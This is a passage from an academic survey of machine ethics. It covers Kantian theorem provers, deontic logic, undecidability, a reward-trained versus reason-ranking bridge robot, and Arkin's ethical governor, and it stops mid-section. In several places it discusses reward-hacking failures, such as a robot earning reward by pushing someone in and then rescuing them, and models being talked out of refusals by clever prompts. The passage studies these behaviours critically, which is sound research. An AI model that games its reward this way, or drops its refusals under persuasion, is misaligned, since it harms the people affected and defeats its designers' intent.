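In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), McLaren points out that ethical principles are too abstract to use easily in formal deduction, and that philosophers have never agreed on which moral theory is best. He therefore wanted SIROCCO to help people reason and leave the decision to them. The Andersons object that even if ethics is hard to define in general, it may not be hard to define in every domain. They think a program limited to a narrow domain could give verdicts consistent with earlier decisions, and that people seeking advice would find those verdicts useful.

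The Andersons are right that disagreement among theories is a poor reason to withhold every verdict. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that the engineer should warn the tenants. If the board has repeatedly put safety before confidentiality in such cases, a frightened engineer may need to be told to speak up, and a list of six relevant provisions could make the question look more open than it is.

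It is hard to know which cases are clear, because a new case may match a dozen precedents in everything the program records and still contain a fact that changes the verdict. For example, the engineer might have learned that the city's inspectors had already evacuated the building. A program that gave a provisional verdict and showed the closest precedents on both sides would answer much of the Andersons' complaint, and the engineer could still notice that the building is now empty.

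## Kantian machines and theorem provers: a proof as a justification

McLaren left the verdict to SIROCCO's users partly because he thought ethical principles were too abstract for formal deduction. Other researchers have tried deduction anyway. If they succeed, a machine could give a valid proof of its verdict, and anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the verdict.

### Powers's Kantian machine

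Immanuel Kant thought that we should act only on maxims that we could will to be universal laws. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, such as "I will make a false promise to get money". Kant's approach appeals to programmers because it gives a procedure instead of a list of forbidden actions. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) suggests that a machine could carry out this procedure as a consistency test, by rewriting the maxim as a law for everyone and looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, the action is forbidden. If the maxim of *not* acting leads to a contradiction, the action is required. Otherwise the action is merely permitted.

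Powers worries that the test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. "I will hit anyone who annoys me" isn't contradictory, even as a law for everyone. A machine can find a problem with false promises only if it also has some information about lenders. Powers therefore considers adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but then the verdicts depend on which ones somebody chose to add.

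His other worry is about the kind of logic these rules need. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Moral rules often don't work like that. For example, if Tom has borrowed Ann's knife, he should return it, but not if Ann has just said that she wants to stab someone. A non-monotonic logic allows an added fact to cancel a conclusion, and some versions rank the rules so that one can defeat another. A proof in such a logic is therefore provisional. Even if every premise is true and every step is correct, the verdict may be wrong because the machine wasn't told what Ann said.

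*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) distinguishes three versions of the test. A machine could deduce actions directly from the facts, reason with rules that have exceptions, or fit each new maxim into the set it already holds, much as people revise their beliefs. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) notes that all three remained abstract and that it was unclear how a machine would update its maxims.

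### A proof about a false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a much more detailed version, with proofs. In this system an action is permitted only if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the same maxim. Karli wants money to travel, and she considers promising Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. The proof needs three facts:

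1. Somebody else also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Now suppose that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. By fact 1, somebody else makes one. By fact 3, lenders then believe no promises, so by fact 2 Karli's promise won't get her the money. But when she acts on her maxim, she takes the promise to be a way to get the money. She wills a world in which the promise both works and doesn't work, so the action is forbidden.

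It is impressive that the system reaches its verdict without a premise that false promises are wrong. But the third "fact" is false, since banks keep lending even though some borrowers lie. As written, it also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own false promise is enough to stop lenders from believing anyone. Her maxim therefore defeats itself even if nobody else adopts it. And if we add the true premise that somebody once made a false promise, the system forbids Karli to raise the money with a promise she intends to keep. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most".

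Another of Olson's proofs concerns murder. Karli plans to kill Jan, a rival candidate, so that she can get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted Karli's job would kill her, and she wouldn't keep it. The verdict is right, but the proof depends on Karli's job security and not on Jan's death. Suppose instead that Karli hates Jan and only wants her dead. If everyone killed the people they wanted dead, Karli's plan would fail only if somebody wanted Karli dead. Olson could add the premise that Karli can never rule this out, but it would be strange if the wrongness of killing Jan depended on whether Karli might have enemies.

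A Kantian can answer that Karli's fault is making an exception of herself, and that the trouble with her job only reveals it. That seems a good account of what is wrong with false promises. It is less convincing about murder, where most of us would think Jan has the more serious complaint. If so, there is a reason that supports the verdict, but the system doesn't base the verdict on it.

The test takes account of purposes, which a rule against causing harm would miss. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life passes, because the operation would still work if every surgeon did the same. But somebody has to word the maxim before the proof starts, and choosing the right description of the act probably takes moral judgment. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder and might pass.

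### Action plans that state their reasons

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to control the wording by requiring agents to state their reasons. They treat an action as an "action plan" of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The agent must list all of their reasons, and anyone who thinks those reasons justify the action must accept that they justify it for everyone else they apply to.

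In their main example, a customer in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras. The test goes as follows:

1. He states his plan: if I would like a new watch (*C*₁) and can get away with stealing one (*C*₂), I will steal it (*A*).
2. He supposes that everyone with these reasons does the same.
3. He asks whether he could still carry out his plan for his stated reasons.
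4. Many customers would like a watch and could steal one, so the store would lock the watches away and install security. *C*₂ would no longer be true.
5. He can't rationally believe that his reasons would survive, so the plan fails.

In symbols, a plan passes only if ◇P(*C*₁(*a*) ∧ *C*₂(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*₁(*x*) ∧ *C*₂(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))). P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that it is not irrational for the agent to believe it.

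The obvious way to cheat the test is to add details to the plan. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren without an emergency because he is late for an appointment with his boss. So few drivers are in this position that the city wouldn't crack down if they all did it, so the plan passes. Hooker and Kim reply that this probably isn't his real plan. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his reason is that he needs to be on time, and the more general plan of using the siren whenever he needs to be on time fails the test.

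This rules out dishonest descriptions of a driver's reasons, but not odd reasons honestly stated. A driver who really would use the siren only for his boss has stated his reasons correctly, so he passes. He may still fail one of Hooker and Kim's other two tests. One requires a plan to do at least as much good as any other ethical plan available, and a needless siren may fail it by endangering other drivers. The other forbids interfering with people's action plans. If you plan to cross the road once no cars are coming, I violate your autonomy by pulling you back from an empty road, but not by pulling you away from a car you haven't noticed, because your plan never included crossing in front of one.

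### The argument against intuitions

Hooker and Kim offer these tests as an alternative to the Andersons' programs, which learn from ethicists' verdicts. One reason for letting machines drive is that people make mistakes, so it seems odd to base the machines' ethics on human intuitions, which are also unreliable. The programs also have nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but a machine may end up in one anyway, and even doing nothing would then be a choice.

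They also argue that the Andersons' scores can't protect individuals. Suppose a company gives false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, which pleases ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts for 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count for −10,001 to outweigh the total benefit, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to weighted evaluators that add up everyone's benefits, but it is weaker against the Andersons' clauses, which don't add duties together. A clause can make autonomy decisive whatever the benefit, as MedEthEx's did for the religious patient.

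Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, add that we can't derive what people ought to do simply from what they do or believe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom posted racist messages, and it began posting them too. No number of such messages could make racism acceptable. Developers could select better examples, but they would need a standard for selecting them. Asking moral philosophers doesn't solve this either, because studies have found that irrelevant factors sway their judgments about cases as much as other people's.

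Kim and colleagues therefore give machine learning a smaller role. They derive a "test proposition" from an ethical principle and an action plan, a claim that must be true for the plan to pass. In the watch example, the proposition concerns whether the thief could still get away with it if everyone with his reasons stole. A system could learn from data how stores respond to theft, but the data wouldn't supply the principle.

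This division of labor is sensible, and the argument shows that a tally of opinions can't justify a verdict by itself. But the formal approach has moral premises of its own. Kim and colleagues say they don't attempt to defend the principles they chose, and refer readers to the philosophical literature. Hooker and Kim claim to need human judgment only for matters of fact, but one of their examples suggests they need it for more than that.

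Hooker and Kim discuss GenEth's case of a patient who refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. They reject the ethicist's view that respect for the patient's autonomy rules out notifying the overseer, because notifying doesn't stop him from doing anything he plans to do. He may prefer that nobody is told, but a preference isn't an action plan. If notifying would cost him privileges he planned to use, they would require his informed consent in advance. Since they assume that notifying does more good, their tests favor it.

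Hooker and Kim's reasoning is valid if autonomy means freedom from interference with one's plans. The ethicist may have thought autonomy also includes some control over who knows about one's private affairs. No fact about the patient can show which definition is right. Hooker and Kim decide the moral question by choosing a definition before the proof begins.

### Proving that an action is permitted

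*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) separates the proof from the choice of moral theory. People choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation and permission. A robot may perform an action only if it can prove from the code that the action is permitted. If automated reasoning can't settle the matter, the robot stops and consults people. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to test cases because a robot that has behaved well in every trial may still misbehave in the next one. Engineers formally verify robots' programs for the same reason.

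Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support and use her organs to save five people. The other could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save money. Suppose the code requires the second robot to give the medication on time. Writing *g* for giving it on time and O for "it ought to be that", a short proof in standard deontic logic shows that this is permitted:

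1. O*g*, from the code.
2. O*g* → ¬O¬*g*, an axiom: if something ought to be so, its opposite ought not to be.
3. ¬O¬*g*, from 1 and 2. There is no obligation not to give the medication on time, so giving it is permitted.

Bringsjord and colleagues compare four codes and show that only the most humane one guarantees that both patients get proper care. But the logic works equally well with the harshest code, which requires the robots to end the life support and delay the medication. If *g* is replaced with "delay the medication", the same three lines prove that delaying is permitted. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this, express no preference among ethical theories, and leave the choice to the robots' overseers.

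Standard deontic logic can also derive a contradiction from premises that could easily all be true. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a medical version of a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. In standard deontic logic, these four premises imply both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which contradicts the axiom in line 2. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot with these premises could prove that every action is permitted. Other deontic logics avoid the paradox, and Bringsjord and colleagues were working on adapting them.

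A proof still gives more than a table's column of reasons, which plays no part in the table's verdicts. If the robot's builders deleted the obligation in line 1, the robot could no longer prove its verdict from these premises. So there is a much stronger case that the machine bases its verdict on what it cites. But line 1 doesn't mention pain. The builders could derive it from a more general premise, that robots ought not to leave patients in avoidable pain. A critic could then ask why that obligation should outweigh the hospital's budget, and the builders would need another premise to answer. The proof shows what follows from the premises, but the builders have to defend the premises in some other way.

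### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Lewis Carroll described a different difficulty in his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, and Achilles writes it down as C. But the Tortoise points out that he hasn't yet accepted that if A, B *and C* are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and months later he is still adding premises.

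Achilles's mistake is to treat a rule of inference as another premise. However many premises he adds, somebody still has to draw the conclusion. Likewise, a database with a million moral premises and no inference procedure would never produce a verdict. But a theorem prover has such a procedure. Line 3 of the robot's proof follows by modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer *Q* from *P* and "if *P*, then *Q*". In standard deontic logic this is a rule and not an axiom, and the program applies it.

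Carroll's dialogue therefore doesn't show that machines can't reason, or that a machine understands why a conclusion follows. It may be true that a program only carries out a step while a person sees that the step is valid. But that claim needs a separate argument, because a person who demanded a further premise before every step would never reach the conclusion either.

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows that a printed proof can't persuade someone who accepts every premise but refuses to draw the conclusion. This hardly matters in a hospital, where a patient's daughter is much more likely to reject a premise than to argue like the Tortoise.

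### Undecidability and cost

Some critics think the problem lies in computation itself. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this "halting problem" to machines that learn their moral principles from data. He imagines a drone on its way to bomb an airbase when civilians gather near the target. The drone has to decide whether to abort, and if its reasoning never ends, it will strike without having decided to. No checking program could guarantee in advance that the drone will always reach a decision, and Passamonti concludes that such machines can't be moral agents.

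Turing's result doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but engineers only have to build one drone, and they can choose a program that certainly stops. If the drone aborts whenever it hasn't decided within two seconds, it will always reach a decision in time. Aborting may sometimes be wrong, but that is an ordinary moral mistake. Passamonti also claims, without evidence, that a human operator would always decide. People freeze under pressure, so if moral agents had to be certain of deciding in every situation, humans wouldn't be moral agents either.

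Passamonti leaves open whether his argument applies to machines with programmed principles, where undecidability can cause problems. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can settle, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it has a proof. A long enough search will find a proof if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. This is a problem for Olson's system, which includes first-order logic and permits an action when no contradiction follows. A machine can find a contradiction and so confirm that an action is forbidden, but it has no general method for confirming that an action is permitted.

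Bringsjord and colleagues are in a better position, because their robot needs a proof that an action is permitted and can treat an unfinished search as a reason to consult someone. The logic they used for the hospital is also decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives an answer, though they expect to need more expressive logics later. But a patient may be in pain while the robot waits for advice.

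Even a decidable problem may take too long to solve. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Some ingredients are delicious alone and horrible together, so finding the best salad may mean considering every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years. A charity choosing among 30 projects that help or hinder one another has the same problem. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in consequentialist, rule-based and virtue-based ethics, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

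The word "perfect" matters here. People can't compare a billion combinations either, and Stenseke suggests that such limits should affect what we expect of anyone who follows a moral theory. We accept that a charity's director can reason morally even if she settles on a good plan without proving that it is the best. A machine can do the same, as long as its builders don't claim that its plan is the best possible.

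Checking a formal proof is usually much easier than finding one, which also helps with justification. A machine might search for a week for a proof that an action is permitted, but an inspector could check the finished proof line by line without repeating the search.

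## The bridge robot: moral rewards against ranked reasons

A robot that can prove which actions its code permits may still face two duties when it can fulfil only one. It could choose by giving everything at stake a number and adding the numbers up. Jeremy, the Andersons' pleasure calculator and the forerunner of MedEthEx, used a simple version of this method. If an action would bring person *i* an amount of pleasure *vᵢ* (negative for displeasure) with likelihood *pᵢ*, its total is *U* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *pₙvₙ*. Jeremy recommended the action with the highest total.

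Suppose a delivery robot passes an old man who has dropped his shopping. It can deliver its package now or help him first.

| Action | Customer | Old man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver now | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | 0.3 |
| help first | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.1 |

Jeremy would tell the robot to help. A utilitarian who thinks the right action is the one with the most expected pleasure can call this sum a justification, because in her view the higher total makes helping right, and it also led the program to recommend helping. If someone asks her why only pleasure should count, she will need an argument that isn't in the table. But a program can also maximize a number that doesn't measure anything anyone cares about.

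### Rewards on the bridge

Baum and colleagues describe a simple world made of square fields, with a northern and a southern shore joined by a narrow bridge. A robot has to carry a package across as fast as possible. At each step it can move one field, stand still or pull someone out of the water next to it. People wander around and sometimes fall off the bridge. The robot also knocks people into the water if it steps onto a bridge field where they are standing. Anyone in the water drowns after a while without help.

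If someone is on the bridge, the robot should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should interrupt its delivery to rescue them. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is blocking the robot's way on the bridge.

Dargasz (2025) built a working version of the robot for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which also shows how one might train it with rewards alone. The robot gets +1 for delivering the package, +1 when it has rescued everyone and −1 for pushing a person into the water. It learns through trial and error which move in each situation leads to the highest expected total, with later rewards counting slightly less.

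These numbers handle the hard case badly. Suppose the robot knocks the person off the bridge and then pulls both people out of the water. It gets −1 for the push and +1 for the rescue, so its moral rewards total 0. If it waits and the other person drowns, the total is also 0, because the reward function has no penalty for a drowning. The choice then depends on how long each option delays the package and on the small discount for later rewards.

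Raising the rescue reward to 2 would get the drowning person saved. But when nobody was in danger, the robot could now gain a point by knocking someone off the bridge and pulling them out. Adjusting these two numbers can't solve both problems, because a push followed by a rescue earns the same total in both situations. The designers need a third number, a penalty for letting someone drown. With −3 for a drowning, −2 for a push and +1 for a rescue, the robot gets −1 for rushing in and −3 for waiting, and it loses a point if it pushes someone in just to rescue them.

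Dargasz describes a more systematic method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. They multiply the moral rewards by a weight and add the result to the reward for the robot's ordinary task. An algorithm finds the smallest weight that guarantees that the behaviour that earns the most total reward also earns the most moral reward, so a quick delivery can never outweigh a life. The value of this guarantee depends on the moral rewards, which somebody still has to choose.

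### "It maximized the reward"

The bridge robot shows why Knoks and Slavkovik find "it maximized the reward" uninformative as a justification. The designers chose −3 and −2 because they already thought the robot should rush to the rescue, so it is circular for them to justify the rescue by pointing out that −1 is more than −3. Jeremy's utilitarian doesn't have this problem as long as she estimates people's pleasure without deciding beforehand which action should win.

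One of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples is "Cake or Death", a toy problem from a 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one state of the world, baking earns 1, and in the other, killing three people earns 3. The best policy is to ask which is ethical and then do it. Abel and colleagues call this policy sensible, but an agent following it kills three people whenever the answer is "kill". Knoks and Slavkovik allow that the example may be a joke, but it still shows that an agent can do something terrible while perfectly maximizing a "moral" reward.

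Knoks and Slavkovik see two difficulties with treating the reward itself as a reason. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the robot gets a single number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and we can't assume that they always add up. A system with a separate reward for each value does better because each reward can stand for a different reason. But the version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss ranks the values in a fixed order, although which value matters more may depend on the situation. A drowning child matters more than a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but on another occasion a promise might matter more than somebody's welfare.

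They also distinguish a right action from a fitting response. Their donor who gives to look good may still do the right thing, because rightness is a property of the action. Fittingness is a property of how someone responds to a situation, and only the donor who gives because people are dying responds fittingly.

This distinction is hard to apply to a reward-trained robot. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that the robot's move is right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward, and that choosing it is a fitting response for the same reason. But then a right move is always a fitting one, so the difference between the two donors disappears. To keep that difference, we would have to look at what the robot responds to when it moves.

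### Ranking the reasons

Baum and colleagues give the robot explicit reasons instead of moral rewards. They use a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which is built from default rules. A default rule supports its conclusion unless something stronger gets in the way. The bridge robot has two:

1. If a person is on the bridge, wait (δ₁: *B* → *W*).
2. If a person is drowning, rescue them (δ₂: *D* → *R*).

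Rule 2 has priority, which Horty writes as δ₁ < δ₂. The robot looks for a set of rules it can consistently act on. It tests each possible set by asking three questions about every rule:

- Is it triggered? It is if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the set.
- Is it conflicted? It is if the facts and the conclusions of the set rule out what it recommends.
- Is it defeated? It is if a triggered rule with higher priority recommends something incompatible.

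A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The robot can act on a set of rules if the set contains exactly those that are binding. Horty calls such a set a proper scenario.

In the hard case, the robot knows that *B* and *D* are both true and that it can't both wait and rescue. It has four sets to test.

| Set | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
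|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 1 and 2 | none | 1 | 2 | no |
| rule 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | none | no |
| rule 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| rules 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | none | no |

Only the set containing rule 2 passes, so the robot must attempt the rescue. The same test gives one proper scenario for every other combination of facts.

| Facts | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Robot acts on |
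|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | none | no rule |
| person on bridge | 1 | none | none | rule 1 |
| person drowning | 2 | none | none | rule 2 |
| both, and it can do both | 1 and 2 | none | none | both rules |
| both, and it can't do both | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | rule 2 |

The result limits the robot's moves. For each duty, the robot has a list of moves that could begin to fulfil it. At the bridge in the hard case, it can begin the rescue only by moving down. If it has to wait, it may move left, right or up, use its pull-out action or stand still. The lists have no move in common, which is how the robot detects that the duties clash. Since rule 2 wins, the filter removes every move except down. If only rule 1 applied, the filter would remove down, and the robot would choose among the other five as it had learned to do for deliveries.

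Baum and colleagues assume that somebody supplies these lists. Dargasz replaces them with learned components. Not pushing people off the bridge is a constraint, so a filter is enough for that duty. Rescuing someone is a goal that takes many moves, so Dargasz trains a neural network for it, again using rewards. This reward only helps the robot find a good way to carry out a rescue, while the ranking determines whether a rescue comes first.

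### A judge who gives reasons

The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who can be a person or a program. The judge responds only when the robot does something wrong, telling it what it should have done and which fact was the reason. If the robot doesn't already have a rule connecting that fact to that action, it adds one. It then ranks the rule above every rule it had just acted on.

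Suppose the robot has both rules but hasn't ranked them, and it waits in the hard case. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person in the water, *because she was drowning*. The robot already has that rule, so it only changes the ranking, and from then on it puts rescue first whenever the two duties clash.

If the judge had corrected only the verdict, the robot would know that it should have attempted a rescue this time, but not which fact was the reason for it. It might conclude that it should attempt a rescue whenever someone is on the bridge. The judge prevents this by naming the drowning as the reason, which determines the later situations the lesson covers. The robot therefore has more to learn from than METHAD, which was given only verdicts.

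The robot accepts whatever the judge tells it, though. Suppose a second judge thinks the robot should never knock anyone into the water, and corrects it after a rescue. If the robot follows the published update procedure literally, it now ranks rule 1 above rule 2 while still ranking rule 2 above rule 1. In the hard case each rule defeats the other, so no rule is binding, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The robot then has no moral duty and is free to continue its delivery. Baum and colleagues know that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future research. For a first version, they planned to use a program as the judge.

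Dargasz's 2025 implementation did this. Its simulated worlds have up to three bridges, and an experimenter can set how likely people are to fall in or to end up in the water after a collision. Dargasz reports that the robot learned its duties from the judge's corrections and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with a robot trained by the weighting method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Dargasz considers the comparison further evidence that the design is promising, but acknowledges limitations in both the design and the implementation.

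The learning mechanism therefore works, at least when the judge is consistent and the simulation gives the robot accurate information about who is in the water. But a program with fixed rules gave the corrections, so the robot succeeded by learning to judge according to those rules, and its verdicts are supported only if the rules were good.

### Would a table do as well?

If the two duties clash whenever both facts hold, a table with four rows can produce the same verdicts as the robot: carry on, wait, rescue and rescue. The two would then be extensionally equivalent. But the ranking is easier to extend. If the designers add a third fact, that the package contains medicine somebody urgently needs, the table doubles to eight rows, while the robot needs one more rule and a place for it in the ranking. With twenty facts, the table would have over a million rows, while the robot would need twenty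 rules and at most 190 pairwise comparisons.

Correcting the ranking also affects more situations than correcting one row of the table, which leaves the other rows unchanged. When the judge tells the robot to put rescue before waiting, this changes its behavior in every situation where the two duties clash, whether or not there is medicine in the package.

This economy makes the robot rigid. Its fixed ranking has the fault that Knoks and Slavkovik found in fixed orders of values, because rescue always comes first, even if three people are on the bridge and none of them can swim. A table with enough features can treat every combination differently. Horty also has a version in which further reasons determine the ranking, so the ranking can change with the situation, but the bridge robot doesn't use that version.

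The ranking also gives us more evidence that the robot bases its verdicts on reasons. If we delete rule 2, which names the drowning as a reason, the robot stops rescuing people, whereas deleting a table's column of reasons leaves its verdicts unchanged. In the hard case, the robot's reasoning also includes rule 1 being triggered and then defeated, so an engineer can see that the robot took the person on the bridge into account. The table stores only "rescue" for this case, as it does when the bridge is empty.

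This matters to the person the robot knocks into the water. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that in the dinner example, the promise is still a reason after the child's danger has outweighed it, and that it helps explain why you should apologize to your friend. Similarly, the designers of a robot that ranks reasons could program it to go back for the person and explain what happened. They could add the same instruction to the table, but they would have to identify for themselves which rows called for it.

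However, "drowning" is only a label that the robot receives from the simulation, and the logic would work just as well if we replaced it everywhere with an unrelated word. Knoks and Slavkovik separate the question of why the robot should attempt a rescue from the question of why that answer counts as a reason. The fact that someone is drowning answers the first question, and the robot's logic includes it. The second question needs a more substantial answer, such as a theory about suffering or human dignity, which the robot's logic doesn't contain.

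Dargasz sees an advantage in this, because people often make competent moral decisions by appealing to reasons without settling on an ethical theory, and perhaps a robot can do the same. That is plausible for rules 1 and 2, which almost everyone would accept. The ranking is much more controversial, because it requires the robot to knock a bystander into dangerous water to save someone else. Dargasz thinks a robot acting on it is arguably reasoning soundly, but notes that our intuitions depend on how likely the collision is to push someone in, how badly they might be hurt and whether the rescue would still come in time. None of these affects the ranking, whereas a reward-trained robot would at least respond to the probabilities.

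### Ties and weights

Until a judge ranks the two rules, the hard case has two proper scenarios, one for waiting and one for rescuing, and the robot picks one at random. Dargasz compares failing to choose to Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it can't pick one. If the reasons are equally strong, a random choice seems fine, since the robot has a good reason for either action. But a missing ranking may only mean that nobody has told the robot which duty is more important.

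The random choice also favors pushing, because in the published algorithm the robot draws again at every step, and a single draw of "rescue" puts the person in the water. If the robot stands still at the bridge each time it draws "wait", the probability that it is still waiting after five draws is only 1 in 32. Unless the bridge clears quickly or a judge intervenes, the robot will almost certainly push.

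A newer design from the same group handles ties differently. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, imagine a language model working as a therapy assistant. A separate moral module uses ranked reasons to determine which kinds of action are permissible, the language model chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The module has a rule about protecting private information, which covers his location, so the assistant does nothing. An overseer then says that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a new rule and ranks it above privacy.

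If the patient adds that he doesn't want anyone to intervene, the duty to report conflicts with a rule about following patients' wishes, and the module has no ranking for these two. It permits both options and leaves the choice to the language model, which can estimate how serious the danger is. This is much better than choosing at random when a man's life is at stake. But Jahn and colleagues separated moral reasoning from the rest of the system partly because nobody can inspect the grounds of a decision inside a neural network, and the network still makes the decision in this case, which is morally harder than the others.

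Another way to avoid ties is to give each reason a weight. Knoks worked on this with Benoît Alcaraz and David Streit in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024). Metaheuristics are general-purpose search methods, such as the genetic algorithm that set METHAD's weights. Knoks and Slavkovik list the paper among the few approaches to machine ethics that use normative reasons.

Weights can make the robot's decision depend on how many people are in the way, which its ranking can't do. Suppose a drowning person counts for 5 and each person on the bridge for 3. The robot should rush in if one person is in the way, since 5 is more than 3, but wait if there are two, since 5 is less than 6. Each weight also belongs to a fact that the robot can cite, unlike a single total reward. But many different weights may fit the training cases, as with the autonomy weight for refused treatment.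 If those cases all have one person on the bridge, they can't determine what the robot should do when there are two.

### Can an optimizer respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system cannot respond to norms if its every step comes from maximizing a score. The paper is mainly about language models trained on human feedback, but the argument would also apply to a bridge robot guided only by rewards.

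According to Sarma, anything that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. An optimizer converts all values into one score and always picks the option that scores highest, so its boundaries are only large numbers. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

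Sarma also argues that the signal to stop can't come from more reasoning. A monitor that reasons about whether the system has gone wrong could go wrong too, so it would need a second monitor, and so on. The signal has to interrupt the system directly, like a watchdog timer that resets a frozen computer.

The example about accuracy works only if satisfaction can be worth 101 points. If the designers cap it at 50, accuracy always outweighs it. They could also rank accuracy strictly first, so that satisfaction only breaks ties. Sarma replies that such a system must have some threshold at which it stops pursuing accuracy and turns to satisfaction, and that this threshold shows how much accuracy it will trade for satisfaction. But if satisfaction breaks only exact ties, no amount of it can justify any loss of accuracy. Some good moral agents also probably have no boundaries they would never trade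 away. Jeremy's utilitarian has none, and it would be odd to say that she can't respond to moral reasons at all.

A better reply starts from Sarma's own answer to the objection that people are optimizers too. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people don't calculate it when they act. They use the mechanisms evolution left them with, and some of these can override the pull of a reward. The same could be true of a trained neural network. Training adjusts it to earn rewards, but afterwards it runs on whatever mechanisms it has acquired and can run without the reward function.

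Sarma thinks that a model's trained refusals are still only weights in a reward function, and points out that people can talk models out of them with clever prompts. This is evidence that the refusals are fragile. But clever talkers also get people to abandon their principles, and we don't conclude that those people never responded to principles. Knowing that a network was trained by optimization doesn't tell us whether it has acquired a mechanism that responds to reasons, which is an empirical question.

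A more direct reply is available for the robot with ranked reasons, because part of it doesn't optimize. When a person is on the bridge, its filter removes the move, however much reward the move would bring. Sarma says that GRACE, which has the same kind of separation, confirms the argument, because the optimizer needs managing from outside and managing an instrument doesn't turn it into an agent. But Sarma leaves open whether a part that doesn't optimize could meet the conditions in some designs.

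The disagreement is then partly about whether the filter belongs to the robot. When we ask why the robot waited, it seems natural to count the filter, since it helps control the robot's movements. The component that plans deliveries doesn't take the person on the bridge into account, but people also have motives that don't depend on their principles. If a hungry man leaves a colleague's lunch in the fridge because it belongs to someone else, he acts for a good reason, even though he would be just as hungry if the lunch were his.

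## The ethical governor: leaving the justification to the builders

Builders can give a robot a filter that blocks forbidden actions without claiming that the robot has reasons for anything. On this view, the people who chose the constraints and deployed the robot have to justify what it does, and the robot only has to stay within those constraints. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this idea in detail for robots that can kill.

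### Four checks before firing

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running safely. It sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor runs four checks:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
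2. Firing must not violate any prohibition. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions about when to use force.
3. At least one obligation must require the robot to fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement.
4. There must be a proportionate way to fire. The governor searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does as little other damage as possible.

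If any check fails, the robot doesn't fire.

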